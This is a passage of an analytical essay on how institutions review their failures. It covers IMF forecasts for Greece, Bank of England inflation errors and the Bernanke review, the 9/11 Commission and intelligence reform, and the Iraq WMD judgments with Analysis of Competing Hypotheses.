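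In May 2010 the IMF and euro-area governments agreed to lend Greece €110 billion in return for deep budget cuts, tax rises and economic reforms. IMF rules require an evaluation of every exceptionally large loan, and the IMF's own staff evaluated this one in *Greece* (2013). Greek output fell by 17 per cent between 2009 and 2012, compared with the programme's projection of 5.5 per cent. Unemployment in 2012 was 25 per cent, compared with a projection of 15 per cent.

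Part of the error came from the fiscal multiplier, which measures how much output falls when a government tightens its budget by one euro. The programme initially used a multiplier of 0.5, and later versions doubled it.

Olivier Blanchard, by then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh looked for the same mistake across Europe in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). They estimated this equation:

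growth forecast error = a + b × planned tightening

The error is actual growth over two years minus forecast growth. Planned tightening is the improvement that forecasters expected in the government's budget balance, adjusted for the state of the economy and measured as a percentage of output. Since forecasters already knew the plans, b would be close to zero if their forecasts were efficient. For 2010–11 Blanchard and Leigh got −1.095, according to the CPB, a Dutch government economic institute that repeated their work. Each extra percentage point of planned tightening was associated with growth about 1.1 points lower than forecast.

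The coefficient measures how far forecasters underestimated the multiplier, so it has to be added to the multiplier they assumed. If they assumed 0.5, as in the Greek programme, the true multiplier would have been about 1.6. They would then have expected a country tightening by 3 per cent of output to lose 1.5 per cent of output, when it lost about 4.8 per cent.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, objected that the result depended on including Greece. They thought the errors came more from assuming that the euro crisis would fade and government borrowing costs would fall. The objection is serious because the governments in the worst trouble generally had to plan the largest cuts. If their troubles hurt growth more than forecasters expected, the equation would overstate the harm done by the cuts. A cleaner test would use budget changes unrelated to the state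 of the economy, which is the idea behind natural experiments.

The coefficient also changed over time. Blanchard and Leigh estimated −0.70 for 2009–10 and −0.47 for 2011–12, though the second estimate was not statistically significant. When the CPB extended the data, it found values close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15. Multipliers may have shrunk as the crisis eased. But forecasters may also have learned from their errors and assumed larger multipliers, in which case the coefficient would be close to zero even if budget cuts did as much damage as before. Because both explanations fit the estimates, the later figures are weak evidence that multipliers had returned to normal.

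The IMF staff who evaluated the Greek programme criticised its forecasts more than its policies. They accepted that the growth projections were too optimistic, but noted that private forecasters had been even more optimistic. They defended the pace of the cuts, arguing that slower cuts would have needed more money than the lenders could easily provide. They wrote that making private creditors accept losses at the start would have been better for Greece, but that euro-area governments had ruled it out. They also argued that an immediate default would probably have caused an even deeper slump. That seems right, since Greece would have had to stop borrowing at once, but nobody can test it.

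The IMF's lending rules required a borrower's debt to be sustainable with high probability. In 2010, staff could not say this of Greece's debt, and the board changed the rules so that the loan could go ahead. That makes it hard to fully accept the view of some board members, reported in an IMF notice (2013), that the programme's assumptions looked too optimistic only in hindsight.

### The Bank of England's inflation errors

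In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4 per cent at the end of that year and return to its 2 per cent target by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter.

To explain the gap, Bank of England staff put the actual path of energy prices into a model and recalculated the forecast. Energy accounted for about four points of the gap, mostly because gas prices soared around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Rising export prices in other countries accounted for almost one more point under the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff think these export prices added a further two points because companies passed on their costs faster and more fully than usual.

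Much of the error was bad luck, but these figures overstate how much. The further two points came from a relationship that the models got wrong, so it is misleading to count them as an outside shock. The energy calculation also uses a model that the Bank improved after the episode, so it doesn't show what the Bank would have forecast in August 2021 if it had known the future price of gas.

Unexpected energy prices explain even less of the later errors. Since August 2021, forecasts made two years ahead have been too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth, even though energy prices fell faster than expected after their peak. Staff think that higher prices led workers to seek higher pay, which raised prices again. They also suspect a lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages. They have little evidence, because they could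 check only 13 forecasts made one year ahead and five made three years ahead.

Over the decade, the Bank's inflation forecasts passed nearly all the efficiency tests, but its forecasts of growth, wages and unemployment failed several. Kanngiesser and Willems, two researchers at the Bank, applied Blanchard and Leigh's method to its forecasts from 2011 to 2024. They found signs that the Bank had underestimated how strongly inflation rises when wages rise or unemployment falls, and how strongly it falls when interest rates rise. These mistakes partly offset each other, so correcting only the estimate for interest rates would have put the Bank's inflation forecasts even further below actual inflation.

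### Earlier reviews and the Bernanke review

The Bank had already received warnings about its forecasting. In 2012 David Stockton, a former head of research at the Federal Reserve, reviewed it and called for a more systematic study of errors. In 2015 the Bank's own evaluation office found that it consistently predicted too much unemployment. Over the next ten years its unemployment forecasts were still too high, on average, at every horizon the staff tested. For forecasts a year ahead, a model that only extrapolated past unemployment had a typical error about a fifth smaller than the Bank's, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic job-support scheme.

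The Bank's wage forecasts show that past errors can be a poor guide to future ones, so it did not necessarily ignore good advice. The 2015 evaluation found that these forecasts had been too high, and in 2015–19 the three-year forecasts were still 0.9 percentage points too high on average. If the Bank had then lowered all its wage forecasts by 0.9 points, its three-year forecasts for 2022–25 would have been 3.7 points too low instead of 2.8.

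In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting process. His 12 recommendations, published in April 2024, deal with the Bank's data, software and models; with helping the committee that sets interest rates to learn from errors and think about risks; and with explaining the committee's decisions to the public. Bernanke also found that the Bank's forecasts had worsened about as much as those of other major central banks.

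Bernanke wanted the committee to rely less on a single central forecast and more on scenarios, which describe what might happen under different assumptions. He also recommended abolishing the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes around the forecast. But he did not tell the Bank to publish its own forecast of interest rates, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform after Bernanke*. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations.

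Some critics thought Bernanke had been too polite. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting at the Bank*, welcomed the review but wrote that its diplomatic language exposed "deep-seated failings", and they identified others. An Economics Observatory article called the failings "important, worrying and often surprising".

By January 2026 the Bank had improved how its main model handles energy and was using scenarios more systematically. In another model, staff had made interest rates affect the economy sooner. The published forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but it is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. This change lets the Bank be more honest about how uncertain and divided members may be, but it also makes the forecast harder to grade, because a large error no longer shows that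 the committee's best guess was wrong.

### The Federal Reserve's change of strategy

The Federal Reserve also reviews its broader strategy about every five years. In 2020, after a decade of low inflation and low interest rates, its officials assumed that both would continue. They mainly worried that interest rates would get stuck near zero and leave them unable to fight a recession. So they decided that after inflation had been below 2 per cent for some time, they would aim to keep it moderately above 2 per cent for a while. They would also respond when employment fell short of its maximum sustainable level, but not merely because it seemed too high.

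Inflation rose well above 2 per cent within a year. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped its plan to let inflation exceed 2 per cent after a period of low inflation, along with the one-sided approach to employment and the emphasis on interest rates near zero. It kept the 2 per cent target, which it had excluded from the review at the start.

Critics argue that the 2020 strategy encouraged Federal Reserve officials to delay their response to inflation. Britain offers a rough comparison, because the Bank of England had no such strategy. It began raising interest rates in December 2021, only three months before the Federal Reserve, and British inflation peaked higher. This suggests that the strategy was not the main reason for the inflation, although Britain was also more exposed to the price of imported gas. The strategy may still have delayed the Federal Reserve's response by several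 months.

### Who reviews whom

The reviews differed in how much freedom their authors had.

| Review | Who required or requested it | Who wrote it | What it left out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF warnings before the crisis, 2011 | The Independent Evaluation Office | The same office | The IMF's response once the crisis had begun | Management endorsed it, mostly citing reforms already in progress |
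| IMF loan to Greece, 2013 | IMF lending rules | IMF staff | The second loan, from March 2012 | The board saw benefits in timely debt restructuring |
| Bank of England forecasting, 2024 | The Bank's Court | Ben Bernanke | Whether interest-rate decisions were right | The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations |
| Bank of England forecasts, 2026 | A recommendation by Bernanke | Bank of England staff | Interest-rate decisions and the fan charts | Staff made wages and the labour market a priority for new models |
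| Federal Reserve strategy, 2025 | The Federal Reserve's own schedule | Its officials | The 2 per cent target | It dropped the main changes of 2020 |

An institution doesn't seem to need outsiders to be candid about its failures. IMF staff admitted "notable failures" in Greece, in an evaluation that the IMF's own rules required. But they also judged that the programme had been necessary, and because the IMF had made the loan, they were not well placed to conclude otherwise. Bernanke was more independent, but his remit covered forecasting and communication. Neither he nor the Bank's staff set out to judge whether the Bank should have raised interest rates sooner, a question that probably mattered more to the public than the quality of its models.

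Studying institutions mainly after they fail also creates a selection effect. The Independent Evaluation Office found groupthink at the IMF before a crisis, but it did not do the same study for a period when the IMF's warnings were good, so it can't say how much groupthink there was then. Reviews that follow a fixed rule or schedule are less vulnerable to this problem. The Bank plans to repeat its evaluation in future years, and the results from uneventful years would give it a comparison for the bad ones.

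## The 9/11 Commission and the intelligence reforms that followed

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The report of the national commission that investigated the attack, known as the 9/11 Commission, led Congress to reorganise American intelligence. The commission had to draw its lessons from a single attack, and nobody knew when another would test them, whereas a central bank that changes its forecasting method can start checking the results within a year.

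### How the commission worked

The U.S. Congress created the commission in November 2002 through the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* and gave it 18 months to report. It had ten members, none of them serving officials and no more than five from the same party. The president appointed the chairman, and Democratic leaders appointed the vice chairman. The commission could issue a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents) only if the chairman and vice chairman agreed or six members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone.

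The commission's first chairman, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, resigned within a month over possible conflicts of interest, and so did the vice chairman, according to *Birth of the 9/11 Commission*. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, replaced them. Their *Preface* to the commission's report lists more than 2.5 million pages of documents, 1,200 interviews and 160 public witnesses.

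The commission struggled to get some of this evidence. In November 2003 it voted to subpoena records from NORAD, the air defence command. Its *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003) of 7 November explained that it did so after discovering that the Defense Department had wrongly assured the commission that it already had everything. Five days later, another *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003) announced a deal on access to the President's Daily Brief, a top-level intelligence summary. The White House had resisted giving access for months, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

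The White House also set terms for testimony, which its counsel listed in *Letter from Judge Alberto Gonzales* (2004). Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, would testify in public only if the commission agreed in writing that this set no precedent and that it would ask no other White House official to testify publicly. President Bush and Vice President Cheney would meet the commissioners together, in private, with one staff member taking notes. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Grants Extension to 9/11 Commission* that Bush accepted a two-month extension after first opposing one. The delay moved the report into the middle of a presidential campaign.

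The commission issued three subpoenas, and none led to litigation. ABC 17 News' *September 11 Commission Fast Facts* quotes Slade Gorton, a Republican member, as saying, "We've gotten everything we've asked for, but always after a lot of resistance". That was too generous to the government, because the CIA refused to let the commission question captured al-Qaeda members and supplied summaries of their interrogations instead. Kean and Hamilton (2008), in *CIA stonewalling efforts to examine 9/11*, wrote that the agency had also recorded interrogations and destroyed the tapes without telling them the tapes existed. The commission's account of how al-Qaeda planned the attack therefore rests partly on summaries it could not check.

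All ten commissioners endorsed the report and chose not to assign individual blame. Their unanimity gave the recommendations political force, but it also hid any doubts individual members had.

### Four kinds of failure

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination occurred even though some officials had considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered one in August 1999, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as too unrealistic.

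The commission complained that agencies had no routine for following up ideas about how terrorists might attack. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, they had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would come first and collect intelligence on them, and the government prepares its defences. The commission found no evidence that anyone regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda, except to its efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It thought that a red team (people assigned to attack a plan, system or judgment to expose its faults) would soon have noticed that al-Qaeda needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a warning sign. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and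 land a Boeing 747. The director of the CIA received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but nobody connected it with the threats he was hearing about that summer.

On policy, the commission found that officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations had considered it practically inconceivable to invade Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda was based. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the 9/11 attacks, and neither president responded with force after al-Qaeda bombed the warship USS *Cole* in October 2000. The government's capabilities were weakest at home. For example, NORAD's plans for hijacked aircraft covered only those coming from overseas.

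The management failures included basic confusion about whom instructions applied to. In December 1998 George Tenet, who as director of central intelligence led the CIA and, in theory, all the other intelligence agencies, wrote in a memo, "We are at war," and said he wanted no resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials believed they were already doing all they could, so they thought it was meant for the other agencies.

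### The search for Hazmi and Mihdhar

Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications associated with a "Nawaf" and a "Khalid", and intelligence officials suspected the two men were planning something. The NSA could have found Nawaf's surname in its own database, but it waited for another agency to ask, and none did.

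In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. It did not put him on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI. The CIA then lost Mihdhar and Hazmi in Bangkok. On 14 January the head of its al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the group, and the next day the two men landed in Los Angeles. A cable reporting Hazmi's flight reached the unit in March. Several people opened it, but the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work, and nobody acted on it.

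The 9/11 Commission described several more chances the agencies had in 2001. In January an informant for both agencies recognised Khallad, who had helped direct the *Cole* bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This linked Mihdhar to a senior al-Qaeda figure, but the FBI's main investigators of the bombing did not learn about the link until after 11 September. The informant spoke almost no English, the CIA officer at the interviews usually did not translate for his FBI colleague, and the identification appeared only in CIA reports that the FBI could not see.

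On 11 June analysts from both agencies met the FBI's *Cole* investigators in New York and showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The investigators asked why these people had been followed. The FBI analyst had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but the reports carried restrictions on sharing them with criminal investigators, so she did not mention them. The CIA analyst knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and the link to Khallad, but nobody asked him what he knew and he did not volunteer it. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

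An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA understood the significance of the old cables on 21 August. The government put both men on the watchlist three days later, but they were already in the country. On 28 August FBI headquarters asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar and marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to join the search, but the headquarters analyst told him that "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, prevented it. She had misunderstood the rules, and the NSA had approved giving him its information. The New York office assigned the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

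Until August this was mostly a failure to share information, as people often describe it. By late August the FBI knew enough to start a serious search, but it lost time because it misread a rule, gave the search a low priority and assigned it to an inexperienced agent. The commission's explanation was that nobody was in charge of the case. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

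The commission was cautious about what better management would have achieved. It doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist in 2000 would have prevented the attack by itself, since neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country. Detaining them in August 2001 might have derailed the plan, but investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time.

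### Old proposals and a new law

Warnings are easy to find in hindsight, so it matters whether people had noticed these weaknesses before the attacks. In *9/11*, a blog post answering the charge of hindsight bias, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) explains that she spent two years tracking every unclassified proposal for intelligence reform made between 1991 and 2001. According to the Wilson Center, she found 340 recommendations in 12 studies. Nobody had acted on 268 of them, or 79 per cent, and she counted only about 10 per cent as successfully implemented. Information sharing was one of the main subjects of the neglected proposals.

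This is good evidence that the weaknesses were visible before the attacks, but weaker evidence that fixing them would have stopped the hijackers. Among 340 proposals, some will probably seem to fit almost any later disaster, and the number ignored does not show how many should have been adopted.

*The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow, 2012) traces the commission's best-known recommendation, a director of national intelligence, to a report written for the Nixon administration in 1971. Presidents expected the CIA director to lead all the intelligence agencies, but the Pentagon controlled most of the money. Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director, had drafted a plan for a national counterterrorism centre for a presidential advisory board in 2002, before he joined the commission. He thinks the attacks strengthened an old case for reform, but he also quotes the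 historian Ernest May's remark that "Washington teems with solutions in search of problems".

The 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganising the government, *How to Do It?*, proposes a national counterterrorism centre where analysts would pool intelligence about terrorism from home and abroad. The centre's planners would assign tasks to the agencies and track their progress, but the agencies would still carry out the operations. A new intelligence director in the president's office would oversee the centre and the intelligence agencies.

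The commission illustrated how the centre would work with a hypothetical case in which the NSA discovers that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The centre would identify him, then assign tasks to the CIA overseas, border officials at the points of entry and the FBI at home. This example shows only that the design suits the case it was based on, just as an economic model may fit the data used to estimate it and still predict badly.

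Congress passed a weaker version in December 2004, as the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. In Zelikow's account, Bush supported a new director but refused to make the total intelligence budget public, which helped the Pentagon keep control of the money. Democrats would not accept a director based in the White House, because they believed the White House had distorted the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. To placate Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, the administration added a clause protecting the existing powers of cabinet secretaries. Congress gave the director a separate office without direct control of the CIA, and left both the director's budget powers and the centre's role in planning unclear. The Act also set rules for intelligence analysis.

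Zelikow had testified that a new agency without strong powers would be a bureaucratic "fifth wheel" and would make things worse. In 2002 the advisory board had told Bush not to create the post unless it came with real authority. The compromise also made the reform harder to evaluate, because supporters of the original design could blame any later failure on the changes Congress had made.

### The attempted bombing of 25 December 2009

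The National Counterterrorism Center had existed for about five years when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The explosives failed to detonate properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

Abdulmutallab's father had warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria the month before that his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had fragments of information about a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and about a Nigerian who might be involved. Officials entered Abdulmutallab's name in the centre's database, which held about half a million names, but did not add him to the no-fly list or cancel his visa. A White House review in January 2010 found that analysts at the centre and the CIA had access to the relevant reports but did not put them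 together. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted 14 points of failure.

In 2001, the FBI could not act on Mihdhar's visa because the CIA had not told it about the visa, but in 2009 analysts could have found most of what they needed by searching. Information sharing had improved, though perhaps not only because of the 2004 Act, since the government had also loosened the wall and agencies had become afraid of withholding anything. But the problem the commission considered more basic remained. After the attempt, President Obama ordered the agencies to assign specific responsibility for following up leads on the most serious threats, which is close to what the commission had wanted the centre to do.

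One failure is weak evidence of how well the centre worked overall. A fair assessment would also include the warnings it handled well and examine how plots are usually stopped. Zegart lists the attempt among several plots that exposed serious weaknesses in American intelligence, but she counts the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 as a major success of the reforms. Both cases are famous, so neither is likely to be typical.

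### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought the reorganisation was a mistake. He criticised the commission's report in the *New York Times* in August 2004 and developed the argument in a book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). In his view, the recommendations did not follow from the commission's account of the attacks. He argued that even well-organised agencies will sometimes be surprised, because true warnings arrive mixed with false ones and no government can guard against every possible danger. A single successful attack therefore does not prove that the agencies were badly organised. Posner also feared that centralising intelligence would reduce the variety of views and make some surprises more likely.

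The 9/11 Commission quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor, on how clear a signal looks after a disaster, and asked whether its own insights would have been meaningful at the time. Its best answer is that the agencies neglected their own methods for detecting surprise attacks, which they could have used without knowing where or when an attack would come. The commission replied to critics of reorganising during a war that the United States had created the Joint Chiefs of Staff and built the Pentagon during the Second World War.

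The commission also pointed to a period when the government had done better. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, and a customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border. For a few weeks the FBI and other agencies shared far more information than usual, even with local police and airport managers. This shows that better sharing was possible, but the agencies managed it under the old structure, so it supports Posner's argument at least as much as the commission's. Even during the alert, in January 2000, the CIA failed to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa.

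Posner's objection is stronger against the remedy than against the diagnosis, because even a perfect account of the old system's failure could not have shown that a new director would do better. March and colleagues argue that investigators can learn from the many decisions within a single event, and the commission did this well in its diagnosis. Eight of the ten missed opportunities it lists involve the Kuala Lumpur meeting or the two men the CIA had tracked there, which is substantial evidence that nobody was managing the case. But investigators chose the case because they already knew who the hijackers were. They did not compare it with a sample of other suspects from the same period, so they could not tell whether officials had handled it unusually badly. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands,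 of warnings of terrorist threats. If agencies had pursued every lead as hard as this one deserved, they might have had no time for anything else.

### The cuts of 2025

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her office by more than 40 per cent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. The National Counterterrorism Center remained and took on more work against drug cartels, several of which the Trump administration had designated as terrorist organisations that year.

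Gabbard argued that the office had become bloated and that people in the intelligence agencies had leaked and politicised intelligence. Neither argument depends on evidence about whether the office had made the country better at spotting attacks. It will be easy to measure the savings but hard to measure the effect on warning of attacks, because large plots are rare and a weaker office could go for years without an obvious failure.

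The history of the reform offers some support for a smaller office. Zelikow thought the director needed only a small staff, and a plan by commissioner John Lehman capped the staff at 500. But both wanted the director to have strong control over the intelligence budget. The cuts brought the office closer to the size they had in mind but didn't give its director that control.

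## The Iraq weapons failure and tests of structured analytic techniques

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March and found neither stockpiles nor active programmes. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, could inspect the sites and question the scientists, a more thorough check than outsiders can usually make of an intelligence judgment. Congress and the agencies responded to the failure partly by promoting structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to protect an analyst from bias, though hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

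### The aluminium tubes

The agencies set out their shared view in a National Intelligence Estimate. Its nuclear section relied mainly on evidence about aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies had learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for 81-millimetre rockets.

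The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of an inquiry ordered by President Bush, reconstructs the dispute. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but the Army's experts on conventional weapons called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Their two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. The Army's opinion made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already made up its mind.

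The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. Iraq's prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War could enrich uranium four to five times as fast as a machine built from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these slower machines to produce one bomb a year, more than any country trying to acquire nuclear weapons had ever run.

The estimate recorded that the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau both dissented on the tubes. But only the State Department's bureau rejected the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy accepted it on weaker evidence, including a report, later traced to forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. A Department of Energy analyst later admitted that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme.

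The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. But it also found that Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need, which it attributed largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

After the Gulf War, the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated how close Iraq had been to a nuclear weapon, and they were determined not to be fooled again. So when Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission observed that the analysts' theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because they took contradictory facts as further signs of deception. March and colleagues had warned that the striking events organisations learn from may not be typical, and the agencies' experience in 1991 was a poor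 guide to Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002.

### Curveball

The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended largely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. The service passed on his claims but would not let the Americans question him. The Pentagon circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Pentagon unit responsible did not check his reliability, because it considered that the analysts' job. The analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically plausible. Earlier estimates had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the 2002 estimate stated with "high confidence" that it did.

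The estimate attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, but all but one of them had supplied only a single report each. The Pentagon had already issued a notice that one of those single-report sources was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, so analysts went on using it.

Readers of the estimate could see that agencies disagreed about the tubes, but not that there were doubts about Curveball. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers took, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. A CIA division chief said that a representative of the service handling Curveball warned him that autumn that Curveball might be making things up. The division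 chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other sources.

In December 2002 one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She said the evidence offered to corroborate his story showed that he had visited a site, but not that he knew of any weapons work there. A weapons analyst defended him and seems to have won the argument. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had not heard about the doubts when he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Officials disagree about who warned whom. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that one officer recalled warning the CIA director, George Tenet, by telephone before the speech. Tenet supposedly answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted, but he told investigators that he recalled no such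 warning.

The Iraq Survey Group found no mobile weapons factories. Two captured trailers that had seemed to confirm Curveball's story were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### What the inquiries left out

In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the estimate's conclusions were "either overstated or were not supported" by the underlying reports (PBS, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004). It was harsher about the tubes, concluding that the information available before the war indicated that they were for rockets (Arms Control Association, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*). The committee left the question of whether the Bush administration had exaggerated the intelligence for a second report, due the following January (Levi, *Technical Difficulties*, 2004). It did not finish that work until 2008.

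In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported the same month. It could examine how the government had used intelligence, but not whether the decision to go to war was right. It criticised the government for publishing a dossier that left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. It also found that readers thought "likely" and "probable" meant different things, while the analysts chose between them for style.

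The WMD Commission said in March 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission acknowledged that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, in a passage quoted on SourceWatch's page *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. It looked for political pressure on the analysts and found no evidence of any. But it relied heavily on the analysts' own word, and the Department of Energy's admission suggests that an agency may shade its position without anyone asking it to.

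The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the inquiries made the mistake look too easy to avoid. He agreed that the analysis was poor. Nobody had offered a general alternative explanation for Saddam Hussein's behaviour, and no red team had attacked the prevailing view. But he thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion, because hidden weapons were still the most plausible explanation for what they saw. Saddam had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and then obstructed them. Only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop work and destroy stocks.

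Jervis is persuasive about chemical and biological weapons but less so about the nuclear programme, because the purpose of the tubes was a technical question that the agencies could have answered, and without the tubes they had little evidence left. The WMD Commission took a middle position. It called the analysts' starting hypothesis "not unreasonable" but objected that it had hardened into a presumption. If Jervis is even partly right, a perfect method could still have led to the wrong answer, though with less confidence, so a single famous error is weak evidence about which methods work.

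### Remedies before tests

In December 2004, before the WMD Commission had finished, Congress passed an Act that reorganised American intelligence and required "alternative analysis". Agencies took this to mean structured techniques. In 2007 the new director of national intelligence issued analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate assumptions from judgments and consider alternatives. A later version defined both "likely" and "probable" as a chance of 55 to 80 per cent.

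These standards are hard to object to, since they address faults that the Iraq inquiries had documented. The techniques rest on a bigger assumption, that analysts reason better when they follow a set procedure. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, had developed the best known of them, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), but such methods had been largely optional until then. An official American handbook of 2009 said that ACH had "proved to be a highly effective technique" for absorbing large amounts of data. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the handbook cited no evidence for this. Mandel and his colleagues often met officials who thought that the agencies had nothing to lose by using the techniques.

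Heuer himself noted in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or resources to test structured analytic techniques systematically. In 2014, RAND Corporation researchers interviewed managers and analysts and found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected its work. Artner, Girven and Bruce suggest in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that this is because it is often unclear whether a report's author used a technique, and harder still to tell whether the report would have been worse without it.

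### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

An analyst using ACH first lists every plausible hypothesis and then the important evidence. She puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). For the aluminium tubes, the ratings might look like this:

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
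|---|---|---|
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | 1 | 1 |
| Iraq demands very precise manufacturing | −1 | −1 |
| The tubes match Iraq's existing rockets | −2 | 2 |
| The tubes would make poor centrifuges | −1 | 0 |
| Iraq is also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −4 | −1 |

Next she removes evidence that does not distinguish between the hypotheses. Iraq would say that the tubes were for rockets whether this was true or a cover story. The demand for precision was puzzling either way, because the specifications seemed excessive for rockets but were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges. Without these two rows the totals are −3 for centrifuges and 0 for rockets, so the gap stays the same.

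Probability theory shows why such evidence is worthless:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if centrifuges ÷ chance of the evidence if rockets)

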